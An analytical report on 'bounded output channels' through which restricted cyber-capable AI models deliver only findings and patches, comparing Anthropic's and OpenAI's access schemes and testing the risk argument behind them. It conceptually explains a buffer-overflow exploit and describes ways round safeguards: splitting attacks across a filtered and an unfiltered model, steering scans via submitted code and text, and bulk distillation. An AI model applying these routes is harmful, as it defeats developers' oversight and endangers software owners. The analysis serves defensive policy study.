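# Bounded output channels for restricted cyber-capable AI

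## What a bounded output channel is

A bounded output channel gives a user only a defined kind of output from an AI model and does not let the user prompt the model freely. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, use such channels for models that they will not make available to the public because the models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Typically, a customer points the service at its own source code and receives a list of suspected flaws, perhaps with suggested repairs. The customer does not type instructions to the model or see it work.

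"Bounded output channel" is a working name. Anthropic refers to "specific outputs" in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), while OpenAI's page for prospective partners offers "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". An artifact is anything that leaves the channel, such as a report, a repair or an alert. The alternative is direct access, where users write their own prompts to a model and read its replies. A restricted model is one whose developer withholds direct access from the public because of its cyber capability. Examples are Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of defenders in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber.

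### How a flaw becomes a patch, or an attack

Suppose a photo viewer reads a file format in which every picture may have a caption. Two bytes before the caption give its length, and the program copies that many bytes into a space in memory. The programmer made the space 256 bytes long, assuming nobody would write a longer caption, but two bytes can hold any number up to 65,535. If a file gives the caption's length as 4,000 bytes, the program copies all 4,000, and the last 3,744 overwrite whatever is stored next in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and they call the part of a program that interprets a file a parser.

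Such flaws can go unnoticed for a long time because the faulty line runs whenever anyone opens a captioned picture but does no harm until a caption is too long. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a real case. Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

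Someone who notices the missing check in the photo viewer's code can write a finding, which is a report of one suspected flaw, usually with its location, type, severity and a suggested fix. The finding may be a false alarm, for example if another part of the program already rejects long captions. A proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw on demand, in this case a picture with a 4,000-byte caption that crashes the viewer. It shows that the flaw is real but does not yet give anyone control of the machine.

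An exploit is working code that uses a flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as control of the machine. For the photo viewer, the attacker has to work out what lies behind the caption in memory and choose surplus bytes that change it usefully, because random bytes would only corrupt it. The attacker also has to get around the protections that modern operating systems have against this kind of overflow. If the exploit works, opening the picture runs the attacker's program.

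The patch, by contrast, may be a single line that rejects any caption longer than 256 bytes. A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, but only from the machines that install it. A flaw is a zero-day until the viewer's maintainer knows of it and has had time to fix it. Once somebody discloses or patches it, it becomes an N-day, which attackers can still exploit on every machine that has not updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the machines that need it.

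*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them and points out that an attacker needs both abilities. But the two draw on much the same skill. To notice the missing check, a reader of the code has to work out what kind of file would make the copying go wrong, and that is already most of a proof of concept. To rate the severity, the reader has to work out what an attacker could do with the overflow, which is the first step in writing an exploit.

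Finding flaws also depends partly on being able to exploit them. Cloudflare, one of the companies that tried Mythos Preview, noticed that few of its findings were false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at producing exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw exists. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks also saw the model chain several minor bugs into one serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first. A model that lost the ability to attack would probably also be worse at finding flaws, or at least produce more false alarms.

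### What the models can do, and why developers withhold them

The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models on simulated company networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI gave the model a 32-step attack to carry out, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated network was small and had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

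AISI then built a harder target, the Zero Energy network, which has endpoint protection, a separate workstation for administrators and no deliberately planted way in. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), AISI reported testing two general-purpose OpenAI models on this network with their cyber safeguards disabled. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs; the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

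These results should be discounted somewhat, because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant them to work to reach, and no security team was watching the network. Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests for AI models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Because the safeguards were disabled, the test is a good guide to what they have to block, but not to what a member of the public could get from the model.

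Epoch AI's review suggests that Mythos Preview advanced more in writing exploits than in finding flaws. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not show a comparable jump in finding flaws. Reported vulnerabilities rose sharply after the model's release, but so did spending on the search for them. In curl, a heavily audited networking library that other AI scanners had already checked, the model found one real, low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms (a number the maintainers still considered small). If the review is right, a channel that delivers findings and patches but no exploits withholds the capability in which the model was furthest ahead of its predecessors.

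Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the same skill serves both attackers and defenders. In announcing Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected defenders, the company wrote that "the same capabilities" make such models dangerous in the wrong hands and invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. A model that finds zero-days in every major operating system can find them for any user. NCSC New Zealand made the same point in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, writing that flaw-finding is useful to software developers, but that malicious actors will be able to use the newly found flaws at greater speed and scale than before.

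But withholding also keeps these tools from defenders who could use them. By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Bounded output channels are one attempt to reach the many potential users beyond these roughly 200 partners.

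### Three ways to restrict a model

A developer who wants only some people to benefit from a cyber-capable model can control who asks, what they ask, or what the model outputs.

Vetted access limits who can use a model. The developer checks the identity and purpose of a person or organisation before granting direct access. Glasswing works this way, as does Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which since October 2026 has had three tiers for different kinds of security work. OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, has Blue and Red levels that loosen restrictions by degrees. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Axios observed that such programmes leave AI companies helping to decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools. Vetting also depends on the quality of the check. An approved user can use a capable model directly, and so can anyone who gains access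 to that user's account.

Blocking dangerous requests controls what people can ask a model to do. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but adds classifiers, which are automatic filters that sort requests by type. When a classifier detects a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a general trick for getting past the safeguards.

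Blocking is imprecise. A maintainer who wants to confirm the caption flaw and a criminal who wants to use it may both ask for a file that crashes the photo viewer, and a screener can't tell them apart by the wording of the request. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI acknowledged that its screening can also stop legitimate defensive work.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that safeguards robust enough for general release did not yet exist, at Anthropic or, to its knowledge, anywhere else, and that making them "both strong and precise enough" was a major challenge. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. It probably gave up some precision for strength, since it later described Fable 5 as blocking dual-use cyber work, the kind that serves both defence and attack. The filters have since become more precise. Anthropic recorded about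 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1, and says the protection is as strong as before.

Delivering only artifacts restricts what the user receives. The developer, or a security company that builds on the model, fixes the task in advance and gives the user an interface for that task alone. The user need not be a vetted security professional, and there is no need for a filter that infers intent from freely written requests, because the interface doesn't accept them. Behind the interface, the model can in principle use all its skills, including offensive ones, to establish whether the caption overflow is real, but only the finding or the patch is supposed to reach the user.

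The three methods can be combined, and Anthropic uses all of them on a single model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public gets the model as Fable 5.2, with blocking, and vetted organisations get it as Mythos 5.2. Unvetted companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can still have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns results. The methods can also be layered. Anthropic is working with selected security companies to build the model into their products. Those companies' customers see only artifacts, and both Anthropic and its partners run checks meant to keep the model within its task.

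### The claim of 21 August 2026

Anthropic gave its reason for the third method when it announced these products. "The riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model," it wrote, because a malicious actor can then try to steer the model toward harmful uses. If users "can only receive specific outputs", such as a patch or a security alert, "that risk is much lower". In a bounded output channel, steering means getting the model to do something other than its assigned task.

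Anthropic wrote that the risk is "much lower", not that it disappears, and gave no figure. The company offered the statement as reasoning and reported no measurements, such as a count of misuse with and without direct access or a trial in which testers tried to extract something harmful through the interface. Press coverage did not supply this evidence. TNW, in *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), called the distinction between outputs and access "the whole design" and repeated Anthropic's own description of the product, that users have no way to prompt the model for an exploit.

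A criminal with direct access to a model can ask it for an exploit for the photo viewer, but can't make that request to a service whose interface has nowhere to type it. However, the one-line patch that such a service might produce, which rejects captions over 256 bytes, also shows anyone who reads it where the flaw was and what sort of file triggers it. An attacker could use that knowledge during the patch gap. A finding describes the flaw even more explicitly, which is a particular concern if the person who receives it submitted someone else's code. Large numbers of artifacts might also be used for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's ability.

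The user of a channel still has some influence over the model. They no longer write the prompt, but they choose the code that the model reads, and that code can contain any text, including text that looks like an instruction. So the claim depends on whether the artifact is harmless once it has left the channel and whether the user can steer the model through the channel. Anthropic's announcement does not settle either question.

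## How the developers' documents describe the channels

A phrase like "specific outputs" covers services that work quite differently. One lets customers choose the code and write notes for the model, while another takes no input from outsiders. The developers' help pages, announcements and partner rules cover most of the practical details: who chooses the target, what the user may enter, where the model runs, what comes back, who reviews it, and who can still prompt the model directly. These documents are good evidence of how the developers meant a product to work, but they don't reliably show that nobody can make it do something else. They also go out of date quickly; Anthropic rewrote its rules for partner products between October and December 2026.

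### Claude Security

Any company on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning service, once an administrator switches it on. According to Anthropic's document *Claude Security*, users don't need approval from the Cyber Verification Program.

A user first connects up to eight repositories, which store source code and its history. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, Claude then reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes where the software runs, who can reach it and which risks its owner has accepted. It makes a deep first scan, which can take hours, and afterwards scans new changes to the code according to how risky and complex they are. Before the user sees a finding, Claude reviews it to weed out false alarms. All this happens on Anthropic's servers. Mythos does the scanning, and other models handle simple jobs such as listing the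 contents of a directory.

The user can't write a prompt for the scan, but besides choosing the code, they can edit the threat model and add documents, such as a description of the system's architecture. Claude uses both to decide what to flag and how to rate its severity. Each project also has a chat, which runs on a model that the customer's organisation already has. A user who thinks a finding is wrong can explain why in the chat and ask for a change to the threat model. So text the user writes can reach Mythos, as background information rather than as instructions.

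This input has grown. In the spring of 2026, before the service ran on Mythos, Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security* described a simpler procedure in which the user picked one GitHub repository, optionally narrowed the scan to a directory or branch, and started it. The additions probably improve the findings, because code alone is often not enough to tell whether an outsider can reach a faulty function. But they also let the user submit more text to a restricted model.

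When Anthropic moved the service to Mythos 5 in August, it said each finding comes with a confidence rating, a severity rating, a suggested fix and a weakness category from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of types of flaw. The current help page adds the file and lines where the flaw lies, an explanation that can include a diagram of the attack path, an exploit scenario with its preconditions, and a field headed "How the attack works", which covers how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw. Anthropic's course for partners says a finding also explains how to reproduce the problem.

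For the photo viewer, such a finding would identify the line that copies the caption, with a note that the program uses the length given in the file without checking it and that a caption longer than 256 bytes triggers the overflow. A competent programmer could probably turn that into a proof of concept in minutes. The finding is not itself an exploit, and Anthropic does not specify whether the field on attacks ever contains working code. But the company could hardly remove all this detail, because the customer's developers need most of it to confirm the flaw and test a fix.

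The repair happens outside the channel. When the user clicks "Fix" on a finding, a session opens in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and a model the organisation already has works on the patch. A person must review and approve every patch. Anthropic promises on its product page that each finding includes a recommended patch, but its help page lists only guidance on how to fix the flaw. The weaker model therefore probably writes much of the code.

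Anthropic stressed in August that a Mythos scan does not extend access to Mythos anywhere else, but the scan's findings can be used elsewhere. In Claude Code, a user can freely prompt a weaker model that already has Mythos's description of the flaw. Users can also let Claude read findings through a connector, or send them automatically to tools such as Slack and Jira. The weaker models have their own cyber filters and may refuse or fail to write an exploit, but they no longer have to discover the flaw.

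The Claude Security plugin, a related product, has much the same workflow without the bounded channel. It runs inside the user's own Claude Code session, on whatever models the user has, and never on Mythos. According to Anthropic's documentation, its report also gives an exploit scenario, a severity and a confidence rating for each finding. If the plugin runs on a Fable model, the cyber filters may flag a step, which Claude Code then normally repeats on an Opus model. Anyone with a paid plan can therefore get a report of this form, but enterprise customers who use the hosted service get one from a model that is better at finding flaws and has no user in the session to redirect it.

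### Products that partners build on Mythos

Anthropic also wants to reach defenders through security products they already own. In the design it announced in August, a partner's product sends Mythos a defined task in the background. Anthropic's example is a tool that returns a list of suggested patches. The announcement names no product that runs on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* earlier named CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz as companies building on the weaker Opus 4.7, which makes them plausible candidates to build on Mythos 5.

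The rules for such products are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sorts them by what the customer can do:

- In a managed service, the partner's own staff operate the model, and the customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, customers use the software themselves but can neither direct the model nor see its raw output.
- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a tool with a box for typing prompts.

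The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* invited applications only for managed services. By early December, the company was also accepting applications for constrained products, but unconstrained ones were still unavailable. Products that customers operate themselves were therefore only weeks old then, unless Anthropic had made separate arrangements with individual partners.

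A partner needs separate approval for each product. The partner must describe what the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. That seems quick for judging whether an interface stops customers from directing the model, although Anthropic has already vetted the partner by then.

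Constrained products also have a second barrier behind the interface. Anthropic approves them only for Defense Access, the lowest of its three levels of vetted access, at which filters still block much offensive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results of a test that Anthropic ran on these filters. The company set Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges from a benchmark called CyScenarioBench, with five attempts at each:

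| Safeguards | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public access | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

If the same filters work as well on a partner's product, a customer who managed to steer the product would still fail at most attacks of this kind. However, the test used Opus 5.5, and Mythos is the stronger attacker. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 76.3% on the same benchmark, against 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The attempts in the test also looked like attacks, and a filter might do worse with an attack disguised as part of a routine scan.

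### OpenAI's Daybreak partners

OpenAI expanded its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program on 10 August 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, and now calls it the Daybreak Defense Network. The central rule in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) is that access to the models stays with the approved partner and does not pass to the customer. Sixteen companies took part at that point, including Accenture, IBM, Cloudflare and Sophos.

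OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two arrangements for partners. In a product integration, the partner embeds a model in software that its customers already use, and the customers receive "curated outputs". In a managed service, trained employees of the partner operate the model and the customer receives the outcome. A managed service can involve a lot of offensive work. For example, a partner with Daybreak Red, the less restricted of OpenAI's two access levels, can use the model for penetration testing, which means attacking a customer's systems, with permission, to see how far a real intruder would get. The customer sees a report at the end, but an employee of the partner prompts the model throughout, so the safety of a managed service depends more on the partner's staff than on any interface.

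OpenAI's written conditions are looser than Anthropic's. It gives examples of safeguards that may suit a particular job, such as checking who the customer is, setting limits on what to test, keeping logs, watching how the model is used and having a person supervise it. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* concludes that no fixed set applies everywhere and that each customer's safeguards depend on the contract. OpenAI does require companies to go through the partner programme. On its help page, it forbids direct users to resell Daybreak, embed it in a product or use it for their own customers' traffic.

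The company lists sixteen uses by partners, and the artifacts differ greatly in how much an attacker could learn from them. Elastic, which makes security monitoring software, uses the models to improve triage, the process of deciding which alerts deserve attention. An alert might flag a login at an odd hour, for example. Knowing that the login was probably an intruder is valuable to the customer but would teach an attacker almost nothing about breaking into other companies.

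Sophos uses the models to verify exploit paths and cite the evidence for each verdict. An exploit path is a chain of weaknesses that leads an attacker to something valuable, for example from an outdated web server to a stored password and then to a database of patient records. A verified path amounts to directions for breaking into one organisation. That organisation needs the directions, and most of them are useless elsewhere, but they would be dangerous if an intruder read the report or if someone ordered one for a network that was not theirs.

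TrendAI's use carries a different risk because it concerns flaws that many organisations share. The company uses the models to turn patch diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a program before and after a fix) into what OpenAI's page calls "real-time intelligence". From a diff of the photo viewer, the model could produce a rule that blocks pictures with oversized captions, or a description of the overflow. Either would help a customer who has not yet updated. The description would also help an attacker during the patch gap, and even the blocking rule would hint at the flaw. OpenAI's page does not specify which of the two customers receive.

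A partner can sometimes protect a customer while disclosing very little. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, uses the models to propose patches and to plan mitigations at the edge of that network. In principle, it could block an attack there without telling the website's owner how the flaw works. The flaw would remain in the software, though, so someone would eventually have to learn enough about it to repair it.

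### Scans that developers run themselves

If a developer runs the model itself, on software it chooses, and reports the findings to the maintainers, no outside user can direct the model. Google worked this way before any developer had withheld a model for its cyber capability. Big Sleep, an agent that Google DeepMind built with Google's Project Zero security team, found a memory flaw in the SQLite database engine in 2024. The researchers reported the flaw to SQLite's developers, who fixed it before it reached an official release. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind introduced in October 2025, also writes patches. At the time, Google's researchers reviewed each patch before submitting it to an open-source project. In both cases the maintainers received a finished report or patch and had no contact with the model.

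OpenAI followed in the same month with Aardvark, which ran on GPT-5. *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that first writes a threat model for the whole repository and then checks each code change against it. When the agent suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm, and describes the steps it took. It then attaches a patch for a person to review. OpenAI ran Aardvark on its own code and that of selected partners. It also scanned open-source projects, reported flaws to their maintainers and planned to offer free scans to some non-commercial projects. Aardvark became Codex Security in March 2026.

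Claude Security follows nearly the same sequence. Aardvark's fixed procedure was a convenient way to scan code, not a way to keep users from the model, since the public could already prompt GPT-5 directly. The bounded output channel seems to be an existing product design reused to restrict access. This helps explain why the artifacts are so detailed. Companies first designed them to help developers understand and repair flaws, and had no reason to withhold details.

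In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects regular free scans from its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). Projects opt in, so the maintainers influence what the model reads. The service partly fills a gap left by Claude Security, whose terms let customers scan only code they own, not third-party open-source projects.

A developer that runs its own scans can also decide when the public learns of a flaw. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it published full technical details only for some flaws that maintainers had already patched. For each of many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text of its report on the flaw. Nobody can practically recover the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches. Anthropic could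 therefore prove later what it had found without revealing it to attackers in the meantime. A scanning service lacks this control because the customer can pass on a finding at once.

### Who can still prompt the models

Both companies still give some people direct access, and Anthropic widened this access considerably in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos and the company's other leading models. The tiers differ in what the filters let through.

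Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. It has no default limit on users per organisation. Individuals can also apply, including independent researchers, volunteer open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. They need a paid plan and a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and can expect an answer in about two days. An approved bug bounty hunter can therefore now write prompts for the same model that Claude Security users reach only through an interface, although filters still block much of the offensive work.

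Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks. Only organisations can apply, each for up to 75 users, and they must provide evidence such as professional certifications or redacted test reports. They must also attest to security controls that make it harder for an outsider to take over an approved account, including background checks, organisation-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic allows up to 25 users per organisation and reviews every application with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move to this tier.

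OpenAI has two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply for Blue, but it does not include any of OpenAI's specialised cyber models. Blue alone also leaves the ordinary safeguards in place on the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. Organisations with Red still need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI checks their security setup first. OpenAI therefore reserves its most capable cyber model for approved organisations, whereas Anthropic lets individual researchers prompt its most capable one under filters.

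Anthropic's argument of 21 August compared people who receive only outputs with people who have direct access. Both groups have probably grown since October. Someone who wants to misuse Mythos could try to steer a scan, but might also apply for Defense Access under a false pretext or steal the account of someone who has it. A bounded channel doesn't prevent either of these, though it may limit the number of people with direct access if some defenders decide that findings are enough and never apply.

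### The designs compared

| Design | Who chooses the target | What the user may enter | Where the model runs | What comes back | Who reviews it | Who can prompt the restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Customer | Code, documents, edits to the threat model | Anthropic's servers | Findings with suggested fixes | Claude, then the customer's staff | Anthropic |
| Constrained product (Anthropic's partners) | Depends on the product | What the interface accepts, but no prompts | Behind the partner's product | The product's artifact, such as a list of patches | Not stated | Partner |
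| Product integration (OpenAI's partners) | Depends on the product | Not stated | Behind the partner's product | "Curated outputs" | Varies; often an analyst | Partner |
| Managed service (both companies' partners) | Customer and partner agree on it | Nothing; the customer deals with the partner's staff | In the partner's account | Finished work, such as a report | Partner's staff | Partner's staff |
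| Scan by the developer | Developer, or a project that opts in | Nothing beyond the code | Developer's systems | Reports and proposed patches | Usually the developer's staff, then the maintainers | Developer's staff |
| Vetted access | User | Any prompt, subject to filters | Developer's or a cloud provider's servers | The model's replies | User | User |

These documents omit several details that bear on misuse. They describe no check on what a finding gives away. The review stages in Claude Security test whether a finding is correct, and *Use Claude Security* mentions no filter that would remove exploit code or shorten an explanation that was too helpful to an attacker. Anthropic also does not define "raw output", which customers of a constrained product must not see. A finding is itself model-written text under a set of headings, and it is unclear how much a partner must change it before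 it stops being raw.

The help page also gives no limit on how many scans customers may run or how many findings they may collect. Customers can cap their own spending, but this does not restrict anyone willing to pay. They can also create projects and retrieve findings automatically through an API, which could help someone collect Mythos's findings in bulk, for distillation or to build a stock of unpatched flaws.

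It is also unclear which filters apply to Mythos during a scan. Defense Access blocks much offensive work, but a scanner may need to reason about exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Anthropic might therefore run Claude Security with looser filters than it allows in its partners' constrained products. If so, a user who steered a scan would be blocked less often than in those products. Anthropic also does not say whether it screens the documents and threat-model edits that users supply.

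The developers mention monitoring and audits only briefly. Anthropic refers to "abuse prevention measures" that verify that the model stays within its intended scope, but does not describe them. By default, it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. It does not explain how often a person examines a scan, or whether anyone inspects a partner's product after approval. OpenAI mentions logging and monitoring as possibilities and names no outside auditor.

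Some of this silence is reasonable, because a detailed description of a filter would help people get around it. The companies could still publish how many scans their checks have stopped and how many partners they have refused or removed. Anthropic has already released counts of blocked attempts for its access tiers. Similar figures for Claude Security would let outsiders see whether its checks stop anything.

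## The risk argument and its assumptions

The argument that Anthropic gave for its channels in August runs roughly like this:

Premise 1: A restricted model can produce exploits and other material that would do serious harm in the wrong hands.

Premise 2: A malicious user gets that material mainly by prompting the model, and by rewording the prompt when the model refuses.

Premise 3: The user of a channel cannot prompt the model and receives only the artifact.

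Premise 4: The artifact is much less useful to an attacker than the material the model could have produced.

Conclusion: The risk of misuse is much lower through a channel than through direct access.

Anthropic stated most of this argument, but it did not state the premise that the artifact is of little use to an attacker. The conclusion does not follow without that premise, because removing the prompt box would achieve little if a scan returned something nearly as useful to an attacker as an exploit.

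The company's two examples of an artifact, a patch and a security alert, make the missing premise seem more plausible than it is. Claude Security returns findings, which are far more useful to an attacker than an alert, so the argument is weaker for Claude Security than for an alerting tool.

The conclusion also doesn't by itself justify opening Mythos scans to every Enterprise customer. A risk can be much lower than that of direct access and still be too high to accept from users whom nobody has vetted for security work. Anthropic needs the further premise that the benefit to defenders outweighs the remaining risk.

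### Structured access

Developers were letting people use models without giving them copies well before 2026. Shevlane (2022) named the practice in *Structured access*. AI researchers were then debating whether to publish a model's files, its training code, or neither. Shevlane thought they should instead ask how people interact with a model. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let users reach it through an interface that allows some uses and not others.

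Shevlane distinguishes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purposes, and which of its abilities they can use. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building their own version without the restrictions. For example, a quota on queries makes it harder to train a new model on the old one's outputs. A bounded output channel is an unusually strict use control, but it may be a weak reproduction control if customers can run unlimited scans.

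Shevlane's paper describes two early precursors of the channel. OpenAI required approval for applications that outside developers built on its GPT-3 models, and it preferred applications that were "bounded in scope". It would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but not an open-ended one. A developer could build the mathematics bot by inserting each question into a template of sample exchanges, including one in which the bot declined a question about politics. The template was meant to get the model to follow the same pattern. The user's words still reached the model, so the restriction depended on how well the template worked.

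DeepMind went further with AlphaFold 2, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it gave biologists the model's predictions for the virus's proteins without building an interface for them to submit their own inputs. Open-source maintainers are in a similar position today when they receive a report from a scan that the AI developer ran.

Shevlane's reasons for preferring interfaces pose a problem for a service that sends out findings. He argues that selective disclosure works for facts such as medical records but badly for "how to" information, because no amount of it is both enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to generate text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute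 code online and had a fully working chatbot. Shevlane adds that a developer cannot take information back and that recipients can easily pass it on.

He was writing about information that describes AI systems, but a finding has the same properties. The report on the photo viewer's caption overflow is as useful to a criminal as to the maintainer. The customer can forward it, and Anthropic cannot recall it. Leaving out the exploit, like leaving out DialoGPT's last piece of code, helps only if the recipient can't get the missing part elsewhere. So structured access gives a good reason to keep Mythos behind an interface, but no reason to think its output is harmless.

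Unlike a blueprint, a finding concerns a single flaw and stops being useful against any machine that installs the patch. Prompt patching therefore limits how long a leaked finding is dangerous, and this one difference favours the channel.

### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes differential access to cyber-capable AI, which means shaping access so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Under this proposal, developers would promote wide access to lower-risk capabilities. They would manage access to medium-risk ones by controlling distribution and giving some defenders priority. They would deny access to the highest-risk ones by default, with exceptions for a select few, but even then they would try to give defenders an advantage.

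That advantage can consist of outputs alone. Three of the report's four example schemes give defenders direct access: companies that build security products for the energy sector, authorised security researchers, and a small coalition of major software and security firms. The fourth is for a model so capable that its operator will share it with almost nobody. The operator runs the model and offers the results as a service. It might tell a software company about flaws the model has found, or attack an organisation's systems as a well-resourced state would and report the gaps.

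This is effectively a bounded output channel, though narrower than Claude Security. It is intended for mature organisations that many others depend on. IAPS expected that the operator might have to limit disclosure when a flaw is hard to fix, and that after a simulated attack it might release only redacted lessons, without the techniques. Claude Security's findings go to a wider range of customers and describe the attack. Outside the four schemes, IAPS recommends that developers provide cyber capabilities as a service, directly or through other companies, so that less mature defenders benefit while the developer keeps control. The products that partners now build for Anthropic and OpenAI fit that description.

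Output-only delivery was not yet a standard safeguard in early 2026, at least in published guidance. That February, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, listed known safeguards against cyber misuse in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The report's table of access controls has one entry, staged deployment, in which a developer starts with a small group of users and gradually widens it. The list was preliminary, but it suggests that the industry had done little shared work on how to test an output channel before two Forum members began promoting such channels six months later.

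### What the argument assumes

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to state the assumptions behind their picture of an attack, including the tools and skills that the attacker needs. For a bounded output channel, there are seven:

1. The user cannot steer the model.
2. The software that the model examines is the user's own.
3. The artifact, as delivered, is of little use to an attacker.
4. Outside tools cannot turn the artifact into an exploit.
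5. Many artifacts together do not add up to the model's capability.
6. The boundary holds, so that nothing but the artifact gets out.
7. Attackers do not already have an equally good model.

Removing the prompt box takes away the easiest way to steer the model, but customers of Claude Security still supply code and background text that Mythos reads. A channel may therefore need human oversight as well as a restricted interface. OpenAI asks its partners to build monitoring, human review and expert judgement into their "bounded, authorized workflows". A reviewer might notice a strange artifact that the software let through.

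If customers scan only code they own, a criminal who signs up learns only about flaws in their own software, which doesn't help them attack anyone else. Ownership is therefore a powerful safeguard, but it is hard to check, because anyone can copy an open-source project into a private repository and submit it as their own. Honest customers raise a similar problem, because most commercial software contains open-source libraries, and a flaw found in one of those libraries concerns everyone who uses it.

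The developers' own risk thresholds give some reason to doubt that a finding is of little use to an attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major sign that a model has become dangerous. A scan that finds a zero-day gives the customer that discovery. The thresholds usually pair discovery with exploitation, so a finding is only part of what worries the companies, but most attackers could not produce that part themselves.

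How hard the rest is to obtain depends on what other tools the attacker has. A finding that is useless to a novice working alone might be enough for the same novice with a weaker AI model. The Forum notes that people get past filters by breaking a malicious request into harmless-looking steps. An attacker who combines a channel with another model splits the work in the same way. Mythos finds the flaw, which is a legitimate task, and a model with no safeguards writes the exploit, so neither developer sees the whole job. Experiments are needed to measure how often this works.

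Artifacts collected in bulk might pose more risk than the sum of their individual risks, either through distillation or because an attacker can chain several minor flaws together. How much a set of outputs reveals about the system that produced them is partly a question for formal theory.

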